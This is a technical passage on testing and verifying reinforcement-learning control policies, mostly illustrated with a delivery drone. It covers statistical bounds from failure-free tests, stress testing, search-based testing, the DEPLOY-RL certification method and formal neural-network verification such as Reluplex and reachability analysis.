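*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) used a physical benchmark platform to compare agents trained in simulation with agents trained on real equipment. It calculated the gap as 11.6 on its own measure and concluded that the simulation-trained agent did not transfer effectively. A more informative result is that an agent trained directly on the full real-world system reached a human-normalised score of about 0.49, on a scale where 1 usually means human level. The task was therefore difficult but feasible on the equipment, so the hardware alone is unlikely to explain the simulation-trained agent's failure.

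A drone developer usually can't run the same comparison, because training from scratch on a real drone would involve too many crashes. Flying the frozen policy on matching courses in simulation and reality is more practical. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) does this with a vessel that collects floating waste, using the same procedure and measures in the simulator and on the water. If a team counts near misses using exact positions in simulation but a noisy rangefinder outdoors, part of the apparent gap between simulation and reality will come from the difference in measurement.

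### The training run as evidence

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the network's initial weights, the order of scenarios and the actions the agent tries. Two runs with identical code but different seeds can produce very different policies.

Tetteh and Fleming's results show how much training runs can differ. They trained a standard constrained algorithm with three seeds on a simulated running robot. The average reward was 3,255, with a standard deviation of 2,757. The average cost of the worst ten episodes was 597, with a standard deviation of 425. On a walking robot, their own method kept that cost within the limit of 25 in four of five runs, and the cost was 28.3 in the other.

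Developers should report every training run, including the failures, and explain how they chose the one policy they submitted. Tests of that policy matter more than the other runs, but the other runs show whether the developer has a dependable method or was lucky once. This becomes important if someone finds a fault and the developer has to train the agent again. Three good runs are only weak evidence of a dependable method, because a method that works half the time will succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight.

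Training with more random seeds won't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in CoinRun across several seeds because the coin was in the same place in the training levels for every run.

A good training log isn't enough either, since it may come from a different version of the policy. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, Tetteh and Fleming recorded a reward of 2,715 about two-thirds of the way through training, but the final policy scored −628 in testing. Training had continued after the high score, and the test removed the random variation in actions that the algorithm uses while it learns. The developer therefore has to test the exact weights that will go on the drone, with actions chosen the same way as in service.

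To make this possible, the developer should keep the seeds, code and weights under configuration control. The seed can't replace the saved weights, because retraining from the same seed may not reproduce them. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can grow over millions of training steps. Ribeiro and colleagues also ask for the network's structure, the algorithm's settings, the simulator's code and the evidence that the simulator works. For some algorithms, they also want the stored experience from training.

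The applicant can identify the submitted policy with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the contents change. A reviewer can then confirm that the drone has the same weights the team tested. The hash should also cover the software that prepares the sensor readings for the network. If the agent trained on distances scaled from 0 to 1 and the drone's computer supplies them in metres, the drone will behave differently even with identical weights.

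## Testing the trained agent and what the numbers prove

Once a team has chosen the exact weights to submit, it can fly that policy as often as its budget allows and count the failures. The strength of this evidence depends on which conditions the team tested, how many episodes it flew and what it did after seeing the first results.

### Perturbation tests as a designed experiment

In a designed experiment, a team changes several conditions according to a plan so it can tell which of them affected the result. Statisticians call each condition a factor and each of its values a level. For the delivery drone, wind speed could be one factor, with levels of 0, 4.5 and 9 m/s, and command delay another, with levels of 0, 50 and 100 ms.

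The cheapest plan changes one factor at a time, which takes five sets of test flights here. It can't detect an interaction, in which two conditions together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. These invented failure rates contain one:

| | No delay | 100 ms delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still air | 1% | 3% |
| 9 m/s wind | 4% | 35% |

A team that changed one factor at a time would measure 1%, 3% and 4%, and might expect about 6% for wind and delay together. The team would have to test flights with both to find the actual figure of 35%.

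Crossing the factors means testing every combination of their levels. RL-STPA's list of perturbations has eight factors, so three levels of each make 6,561 combinations, and five levels make 390,625.

A team can avoid most of this work by covering only pairs of factor levels. A well-chosen set of 27 combinations includes every pair of levels from any two of the eight three-level factors. It would include flights with both strong wind and long delays, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when a sensor is also blocked.

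The test ranges should extend somewhat beyond the operating envelope. If the agent passes every test, the team doesn't know how close it came to failing, and a slightly stronger gust at the real site could cause a failure.

A crossed experiment gives a failure rate for each combination of conditions but no overall rate. To estimate the overall rate, the team can draw each episode's conditions at random, with the frequencies it expects at the real site. These episodes will rarely include extreme conditions, so the team still needs the crossed experiment to learn which conditions make the agent fail.

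### What a clean test proves

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, it completes n episodes without a failure with probability p^n. A mediocre agent can therefore pass a short test by luck. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 successes in 20 episodes, this gives a lower bound of 86.1%, so the delivery drone could still fail about one episode in seven in still air despite its perfect score. Its 19 successes in 20 episodes at 4.5 m/s give a lower bound of only 78.4%.

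| Episodes, all successful | 95% lower bound on success rate | Failure rate not yet ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 86.1% | 1 in 7 |
| 59 | 95.0% | 1 in 20 |
| 299 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

If n episodes run without a failure, the team can claim a failure rate of at most about 3/n. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures, or about 4,700 in total if one fails.

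The 95% confidence level limits how often the method misleads people. If an agent's true success rate is 86.1% or lower, it will succeed in all 20 test episodes at most one time in 20. An agent that succeeds in all 20 doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being better than 86.1%, because that chance also depends on how good the agent was likely to be before the test.

The formula is also valid only if episodes are independent. A frozen policy that starts from the same place, in the same simulated forest with the same gusts, makes the same flight every time, so 20 repetitions count as one. Time steps within a flight are not independent either, because each position depends on the one before. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as a separate trial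 but concede that this is approximate at best.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/T after T hours without a failure. The limit for an airliner's worst failures is about one per billion hours. To support that limit, a developer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft 342 years of continuous flying.

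In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used arithmetic of this kind in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that testing can't establish such rates for any software. Their example allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

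Developers repair programs as they test them, and the record of repairs can show the failure rate falling, but reaching the required level can take far too long. Butler and Finelli estimated the time using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended this trend to a system that receives ten inputs a second. Developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The last repairs take nearly all the time because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

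Slow systems are an exception because testers can run inputs faster than the system would receive them in use. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

### Replies to the argument

A thousand computers, each simulating flight at a thousand times its real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back after 20 years on their own paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which made an argument similar to Butler and Finelli's. They accept that cheap computing has changed what is feasible, but point out that the doubt then moves to the test equipment and to the program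 that decides whether each run passed.

The simulated physics is another source of doubt about a learned policy. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits an effect that causes one crash every 1,000 hours, that possibility alone adds an expected crash rate of one per 100,000 hours. This is 10,000 times the target, and testing for more hours in the same simulator won't reduce it.

Another reply is to combine tests with other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) agrees that it would take an infeasible amount of testing to show that a system meets the strictest requirements from failure-free operation alone. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few beliefs that earlier evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

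In a simple case, the assessor starts with a probability c that the agent never fails within its operating envelope. If it can fail, the assessor pessimistically assumes a failure rate just above the claimed limit b, because that agent would be the hardest to catch. After n clean episodes, the assessor's confidence that the claim is true is:

c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n)

With c at 90% and b at 1 in 1,000, confidence reaches 95% after 747 failure-free episodes, about a quarter of the 2,995 in the table. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same starting belief reduces the requirement to about 750 million hours, which is still too many to test on real aircraft.

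The starting belief is also hard to justify for a neural policy. For a short, readable program, an assessor might cite a proof or a careful review. Littlewood and Strigini regard good engineering practice as evidence that a program may contain no faults, which is different from evidence of a low failure rate. An agent that crashes in some tests within the envelope has faults, so c is zero and the shortcut cannot be used.

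According to Salako and Muhammad, other researchers have used the Bayesian approach to plan staged deployment, in which a developer limits the risk at first and gains confidence as safe operation accumulates. Their own work concerns how much detail the records contain. A car's safety monitor can brake for no reason or miss a real danger, and an assessor can't tell which happened from a log that contains only the number of errors. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A drone log that recorded every failure as "mission failed" would have the same weakness, because a package left 0.6 m from the target and a crash into a person would get the same entry.

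Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and they deny having set a fixed one. They disagree with some practitioners who conclude that nobody should ask for failure rates at all, and report that people have cited their argument to defend certification without them.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a similar view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, however, that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding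 safety level, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli's argument seems right for an airliner's flight controls, but it matters much less for a drone over empty fields. If the customer accepts one crash in 1,000 deliveries, a simulator could fly the 2,995 episodes quickly. The main remaining question would be whether its results carry over to real flights. For systems whose requirements are too strict to demonstrate, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly accept a less strict requirement, at least early in service, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

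### Picking a winner and reusing a test

A team can run enough episodes and still fool itself. If it trains ten agents that each succeed 90% of the time and gives each one 20 episodes, any one of them has a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of a perfect score. The chance that at least one of the ten gets 20 out of 20 is:

1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^10 ≈ 73%

The team would probably submit that agent and report that it never failed, although it is no better than the other nine.

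The 86.1% bound is unreliable here too, because it assumes that the team tested only one agent. If all ten agents had a true success rate of 85%, there would be a 33% chance that at least one got a perfect score. The team would then wrongly claim that this agent succeeds at least 86.1% of the time. The method is meant to limit the chance of such an error to 5%.

The simplest remedy is to fly the chosen agent through new episodes and count only those. A team that can't run more episodes can instead divide the 5% error probability by the number of agents tested before calculating the bound. With ten agents, 20 successes in 20 episodes then support a success rate of at least 76.7%. Either way, a reviewer needs to know how many agents the team tested, counting each seed and each version saved during a training run separately.

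Retraining the agent on the test's perturbations also spoils the test for reuse. As with the drone's retraining in wind, a better score in conditions the agent has practised is weak evidence of how it will perform in others. If the test also uses a fixed list of forests, the agent may have learned those particular forests.

Training and test conditions can safely come from the same range if that range matches the real site and the team draws new test episodes at random. Repeated attempts are still a problem. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing a 20-episode test that allows no failures. If the team tests it five times, retraining it between tests without improving it, the chance of at least one pass rises to 48%.

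To avoid this, a team can set aside a final test, decide its length in advance and run it once. If the agent fails, the team needs a new final test for the next version. A team that restarts the count of clean episodes from zero after a repair ignores what the failure revealed about the training method, and the repair could have introduced a new fault.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most test flights reveal nothing. Importance sampling deliberately tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference:

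estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (p(x) / q(x)), summed over the failed episodes

Here x is the set of conditions in an episode, p(x) is their probability in service, and q(x) is the probability the tester gave them. A failure under conditions that the tester made 500 times more likely than in service counts as 1/500 of a failure.

If severe gusts occur on one delivery in 1,000 and the drone crashes in 20% of them, its crash rate from gusts is 1 in 5,000, and a team would need about 500,000 ordinary flights to observe 100 such crashes. If the team instead puts severe gusts in half of its test flights, it can expect 100 crashes in 1,000 flights. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of gusts divided by their frequency in the test, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate of 1 in 5,000.

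The method works badly if the tester has misjudged which conditions are dangerous. One crash in ordinary weather would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 450. The method also depends on knowing p(x). If severe gusts are three times as common as in the weather records, the true crash rate from gusts is three times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have applied the method to self-driving cars, and that such approaches typically depend on detailed data or validated models.

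### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to attack the system under test. A second agent, the adversary, controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts or the movements of other aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gives the adversary three kinds of reward:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed, if the run ends without one
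- the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance along the way

The miss distance helps the adversary improve before it has found any failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. Three gusts that each have a probability of 1 in 10 have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000, so a failure they cause scores higher than one caused by a single gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

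The study tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X isn't a neural policy, but the method treats whatever it tests as a black box. The study counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 search iterations each, the adversary found 18 near mid-air collisions. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 iterations each, it found 25. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none when given the same computing time as the search.

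Some of these failures were useful to the designers. In one, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they got closer without separating in height. The ACAS X team already knew about the problem and was working on it. Other failures would hardly ever happen, because they required a pilot to manoeuvre very aggressively.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters, but this is not a collision rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision and the adversary then searched for ways to cause one. The study gives a likelihood for each failure, but it applies only to that exact sequence of events, and nobody knows how many other sequences also fail. In the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it.

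A variant of the method looks for cases in which one system fails and another doesn't. Across 27,000 simulated paths in each direction, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with the older system, TCAS. A team with two candidate agents could use it to find where each is weaker. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to software that predicts an aircraft's route, and found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did.

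### STARLA

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a method that searches for failures by recombining past episodes. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates from a population and combines or alters them to produce new ones.

STARLA groups situations if the agent gives each action nearly the same value in all of them. It can then join the start of one episode to the end of another where both pass through the same group. Occasionally it alters a situation slightly, for example by changing the angle of a pole the agent is balancing. A separate model, trained on past episodes, predicts which candidate episodes will end in failure, so the search doesn't have to simulate every one. At the end, STARLA runs the best candidates to check that they do fail.

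The researchers tested two agents on standard problems. In Cart-Pole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and failure means the cart leaves its track. In Mountain Car, an agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley, and failure means the car crosses the left edge.

| Problem | Episodes | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found by random testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
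| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |

These budgets exclude the random episodes that STARLA starts from. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included 1,500 of those episodes, STARLA still found more failures, 2,861 to 2,291 in Cart-Pole and 657 to 591 in Mountain Car.

The gains are real but modest, and random testing already found failures in a third of Cart-Pole episodes. No customer would deploy an agent that bad. Failures could be much harder to find in a good agent, because the predictive model learns from examples of failure. If the agent failed in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, the initial 1,500 random episodes would probably contain no failures. STARLA can also use failures from training, but those come from earlier versions of the policy.

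Some of the counted failures may also be unrealistic. If the agent departs from the planned episode during the final check, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the observation in the plan. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by comparing it to sensor noise, and report that 94% of the replaced Cart-Pole observations were within a cosine distance of 0.25 of the originals. But that distance allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two observations, which seems generous.

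STARLA also produces rules that describe when the agent fails. One rule might be that the drone fails when it enters a turn above some speed with a trunk on its left. A team could use this rule to narrow the operating envelope or choose new training conditions. The team still could not safely assume that the rules cover every failure, and Zolfagharian (2024) accepts in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* that no testing method can guarantee finding them all.

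### Adversarial policies

Many researchers test agents by slightly altering what the agents observe, as attackers do with image classifiers. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that this often produces situations that couldn't occur. An adversarial policy avoids this problem because it controls another participant, such as a second drone, and can affect the agent only by moving in the shared environment.

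Researchers have trained adversarial opponents in simulated robot contests and in the board game Go. Agents that beat ordinary opponents have lost badly to these adversaries, which had learned to create situations the agents handled poorly. The adversaries were often not good at the game, and a weak ordinary player could sometimes have beaten them.

These results show that strong average performance can hide serious weaknesses, but not how often a drone would meet an opponent that searches for them. A thief who wants the package might do so, but birds and other delivery drones have no reason to.

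### Which methods give a probability

| Method | What it produces | Failure probability? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random episodes that match service conditions | A count of failures | Yes, with a bound |
| Crossed perturbations | A failure rate for each combination | Only after weighting by how common each combination is |
| Importance sampling | A weighted count of failures | Yes, if the real frequencies are known |
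| Adaptive stress testing | Likely sequences that end in failure | No |
| STARLA | Failing episodes and rules about them | No |
| Adversarial policies | Ways for an opponent to defeat the agent | No |

One failure can be enough to reject an agent, but no number of searches that find nothing can prove the agent is safe. A team shouldn't include failures it found by searching when it estimates the failure rate from random episodes, because the search didn't choose those episodes at random.

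### DEPLOY-RL and its three verdicts

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) aims to combine a search with a statistical guarantee. The method examines a trained policy for an industrial process and returns one of three verdicts: deploy, abstain or no-go. If the verdict is abstain, a conventional controller runs the process instead.

The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that specifies how often each level of stress occurs in service, the highest acceptable failure rate (5% by default), the permitted risk of a wrong approval (10%) and the conventional controller to fall back on. For a simulated paper mill, the stresses were sensor noise, delay and drift.

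Each simulated run receives a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

A run fails if its score is below 0.8. This definition is lenient, since a run with a violation rate of 30% and values of 0.1 for the other two terms scores exactly 0.8 and passes.

The method then looks for the boundary between passing and failing. For the drone, that would lie somewhere between winds of 4.5 and 9 m/s. A statistical model predicts the score μ at every untested combination of stresses, along with its uncertainty σ, and the method next tests the combination x with the highest value of:

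−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The first term favours combinations near the boundary, and the second favours those for which the model's predictions are uncertain. In the third, w is larger for stresses that are common under the contract, so the method runs few tests on parts of the boundary that the process will rarely approach. The numbers β and γ set the balance between the terms.

These tests concentrate on borderline conditions, so their failure rate would be misleading. A small neural network, called the certifier, uses a summary of the tests to predict a risk between 0 and 1. Conformal calibration then adds a safety margin based on the certifier's errors on other policies.

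Jang and colleagues used about 500 calibration policies. They ran each one under conditions drawn at random from the contract and labelled it unsafe if more than 5% of its runs failed. The certifier's error is 1 minus the predicted risk for an unsafe policy, and zero for a safe one. With 500 errors in ascending order, the 451st is the margin. If the margin were 0.02, the verdicts would be:

- Deploy, if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 0.05. A predicted risk of 0.01 would pass.
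- Abstain, if the predicted risk is at most 0.05 but the margin takes it over. An example is 0.04.
- No-go, if the predicted risk alone is above 0.05.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The new policy and the calibration policies are interchangeable, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same source.
- The runs that label the calibration policies are separate from those used in the search and in training the certifier.
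- The certifier doesn't change after calibration, and it has never seen the policies in question.
- The acceptable failure rate is below 50%.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Jang and colleagues list selection bias as one way to violate it, and developers normally submit the best agent they have. In RLQP, for example, the team would need to run DEPLOY-RL on an agent it hadn't chosen for its test results. The calibration policies came from 18 training configurations and 28 random seeds, which the team describes as a practical approximation.

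The guarantee limits to 10% the chance that a randomly drawn policy is both unsafe and approved, but the share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the method approves 40 policies out of 100, up to ten of them could be unsafe on average, which is a quarter of those approved.

Jang's team tested its method on a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 21 kinds of disturbance. Averaged over the two, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, and 88.6% of all policies received a definite verdict. Of the 14 alternatives, the one with the lowest share of unsafe approvals had 8.6%, and it gave a definite verdict on 79.8% of policies. The team's search needed 152 simulated runs per policy. The alternatives needed at least 185, and one based on adaptive stress testing needed 280.

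The abstain verdict prevented many unsafe approvals; without it, their rate rose to 16.4%. The rate also rose when real conditions differed from the contract, to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% mismatch to 9.2%. All these results come from simulation, and Jang and colleagues say the method shouldn't replace certification in fields such as aviation.

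For a single agent, a plain random test may be the better choice. If 59 episodes drawn from the contract all succeed, the team can claim a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, and with 152 episodes it can allow two failures. This test needs no certifier or calibration policies, and the claim applies to the specific agent tested, provided that the team chose it before the test. DEPLOY-RL's 152 runs also exclude calibration, which adds 250,000 runs at 500 for each of 500 policies. Training those policies first, at the drone's 20 million time steps each, would take 10 billion steps. That much computation makes more sense for a company that has to judge hundreds of similar policies, such as one for every production line.

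## Formal verification of a policy

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically how a policy behaves on inputs that nobody tested, which even thousands of clean test flights cannot show. A program called a verifier takes the policy's frozen weights and a written property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite.

### Proofs about a policy and proofs about a flight

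For a policy π, a set X of observations and a set Y of acceptable actions, the simpler kind of proof establishes that:

for every x in X, π(x) is in Y

For the delivery drone, X might contain every observation with an obstacle less than 1 m ahead, and Y every command that slows the drone. The proof would cover combinations of sensor readings that no test produced. But it deals with one observation at a time and doesn't show where the command takes the drone. A drone whose policy passes could still hit a tree, because at 15 m/s it can't stop within 1 m.

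A closed-loop proof includes the environment. It needs a model f that gives the next state of the drone and its surroundings:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(o(s_t)), w_t)

Here s_t is the state at step t, o(s_t) is the sensor reading in that state, and w_t is a disturbance such as a gust. The proof shows that s_t never enters the set U of unsafe states, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed sequence of disturbances. For the drone, U would contain every position within 0.25 m of an obstacle. This guarantee is much closer to what a customer wants to know, but proving it requires equations for the drone, the wind and the rangefinder.

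### Bound propagation by hand

The fastest verifiers take a range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain the outputs. Consider a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

ReLU is a common operation in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, goes as follows:

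1. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.5.
2. 0.5 − x also lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.5.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The true range is 0 to 0.5, because y is the distance from x to 0.5. Step 3 adds the two largest values, but the first ReLU reaches 0.5 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is 0. The calculated range is safe to rely on, since it contains every true output. But this method couldn't prove a requirement that y never exceed 0.6, even though y would meet it.

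An exact method considers separate cases. If x is at most 0.5, the first ReLU gives zero and y lies between 0 and 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, the second ReLU gives zero and y has the same range. Two cases are enough here, but every additional ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so exact methods can be very slow.

A compromise is to replace each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.25. Using this line for both ReLUs gives:

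y ≤ 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.25 + 0.5(0.5 − x) + 0.25 = 0.5

The x terms cancel, so this bound is exact without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs usually add up, and the bounds become loose again. The leading tools therefore use branch and bound. They start with quick-to-compute bounds and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose to settle the question.

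### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified avionics. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace the table. Although the networks learned from the table rather than by trial and error, verifying them poses the same problem as verifying a frozen policy.

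Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Earlier tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The researchers also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is not in Y. It describes the network as a set of linear equations plus one constraint per ReLU, starts with values that may violate some of them, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times.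 If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is true. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

Their results included the following:

| Property | Result |
| --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | Proven for 41 networks; 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proven for 1 network; false for 35 |
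| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | Both proven for all 42 networks tested |
| The network advises "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proven for the one network tested |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | Timed out on the one network tested |
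| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

Over all ten properties, Reluplex completed 130 proofs and found 36 counterexamples, which took about ten days of computing. Five further checks timed out.

The researchers judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, so the fault was in the property. The remaining counterexample confirmed a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

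The time needed also depended heavily on the size of the input set. At one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 couldn't alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took about four hours.

None of this proves that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. That would take a closed-loop proof, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

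### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,618 problems. Of these, 186 cover the ten ACAS Xu properties, with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. Three tools, all using graphics processors, solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Reluplex spent about ten days on this work and left some of it unsolved, whereas it now takes at most six hours. Even a deliberately simple baseline, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting the problem into smaller ones, solved half of the 186.

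| Networks | Weights and biases | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 s on average | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |
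| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The best tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but each property covered only changes to the pixels of a single photograph, and some covered changes to just one pixel. The results in the two middle rows also look worse than they should because the people who proposed those problems had removed many of the easy ones.

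A drone policy with 20 inputs and 5,764 weights and biases would be small by these standards. However, a useful property would cover a wide range of all 20 inputs at once, and the control problems in the competition have at most six. A verifier could probably prove some simple properties of the policy, such as that it brakes near an obstacle, but the competition results don't show how many.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer partly blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which finished second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI programming tool.

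A score also may not show how a tool reached its answer. SobolBox reports that a property holds when sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer describes these results as unsound, meaning they could be wrong. The competition still credited it with verifying 115 ACAS Xu properties because nobody produced a counterexample, but a reviewer couldn't accept those results as proofs.

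### Closed-loop reachability

A closed-loop verifier can track all possible states over time. It starts with the set R₀ of allowed starting states. At each step, it computes a set R_{t+1} that contains f(s, π(o(s)), w) for every state s in R_t and every allowed disturbance w. The flight is safe for T steps if none of the sets R₀ to R_T overlaps U.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem here because each step starts from the bounds calculated in the previous one. Suppose the state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and at each step the policy subtracts half of it. The true range halves each time. Plain interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as unrelated, so it adds the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0 and gets −0.5 to 1. The calculated range grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is about 58 wide, while the true range is about 0.001 wide. A drone's calculated positions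 could soon overlap a tree, and the proof would fail even though the real drone would never approach the tree.

Better tools keep track of how the action depends on the state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition for such tools. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a branch-and-bound tool for the same kind of problem. On the competition's benchmarks, most of the error in the tool's bounds came from the equations for the vehicle or machine, and little from the network. In one benchmark, where a 500-neuron network steers a unicycle-like vehicle, only seven neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative in the first pass, so splitting neurons didn't help. These results suggest that, for small controllers, faster network verification alone won't make closed-loop proofs much easier.

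A reachability proof also covers only the steps up to T. A proof for ten seconds of flight doesn't cover the eleventh second unless the set of states reachable at the end fits inside the set of starting states, in which case the same argument applies again.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids the time limit. It is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

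- B(s) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- From any state with B(s) ≤ 0, the policy's action leads to another state with B ≤ 0, whatever the allowed disturbance.

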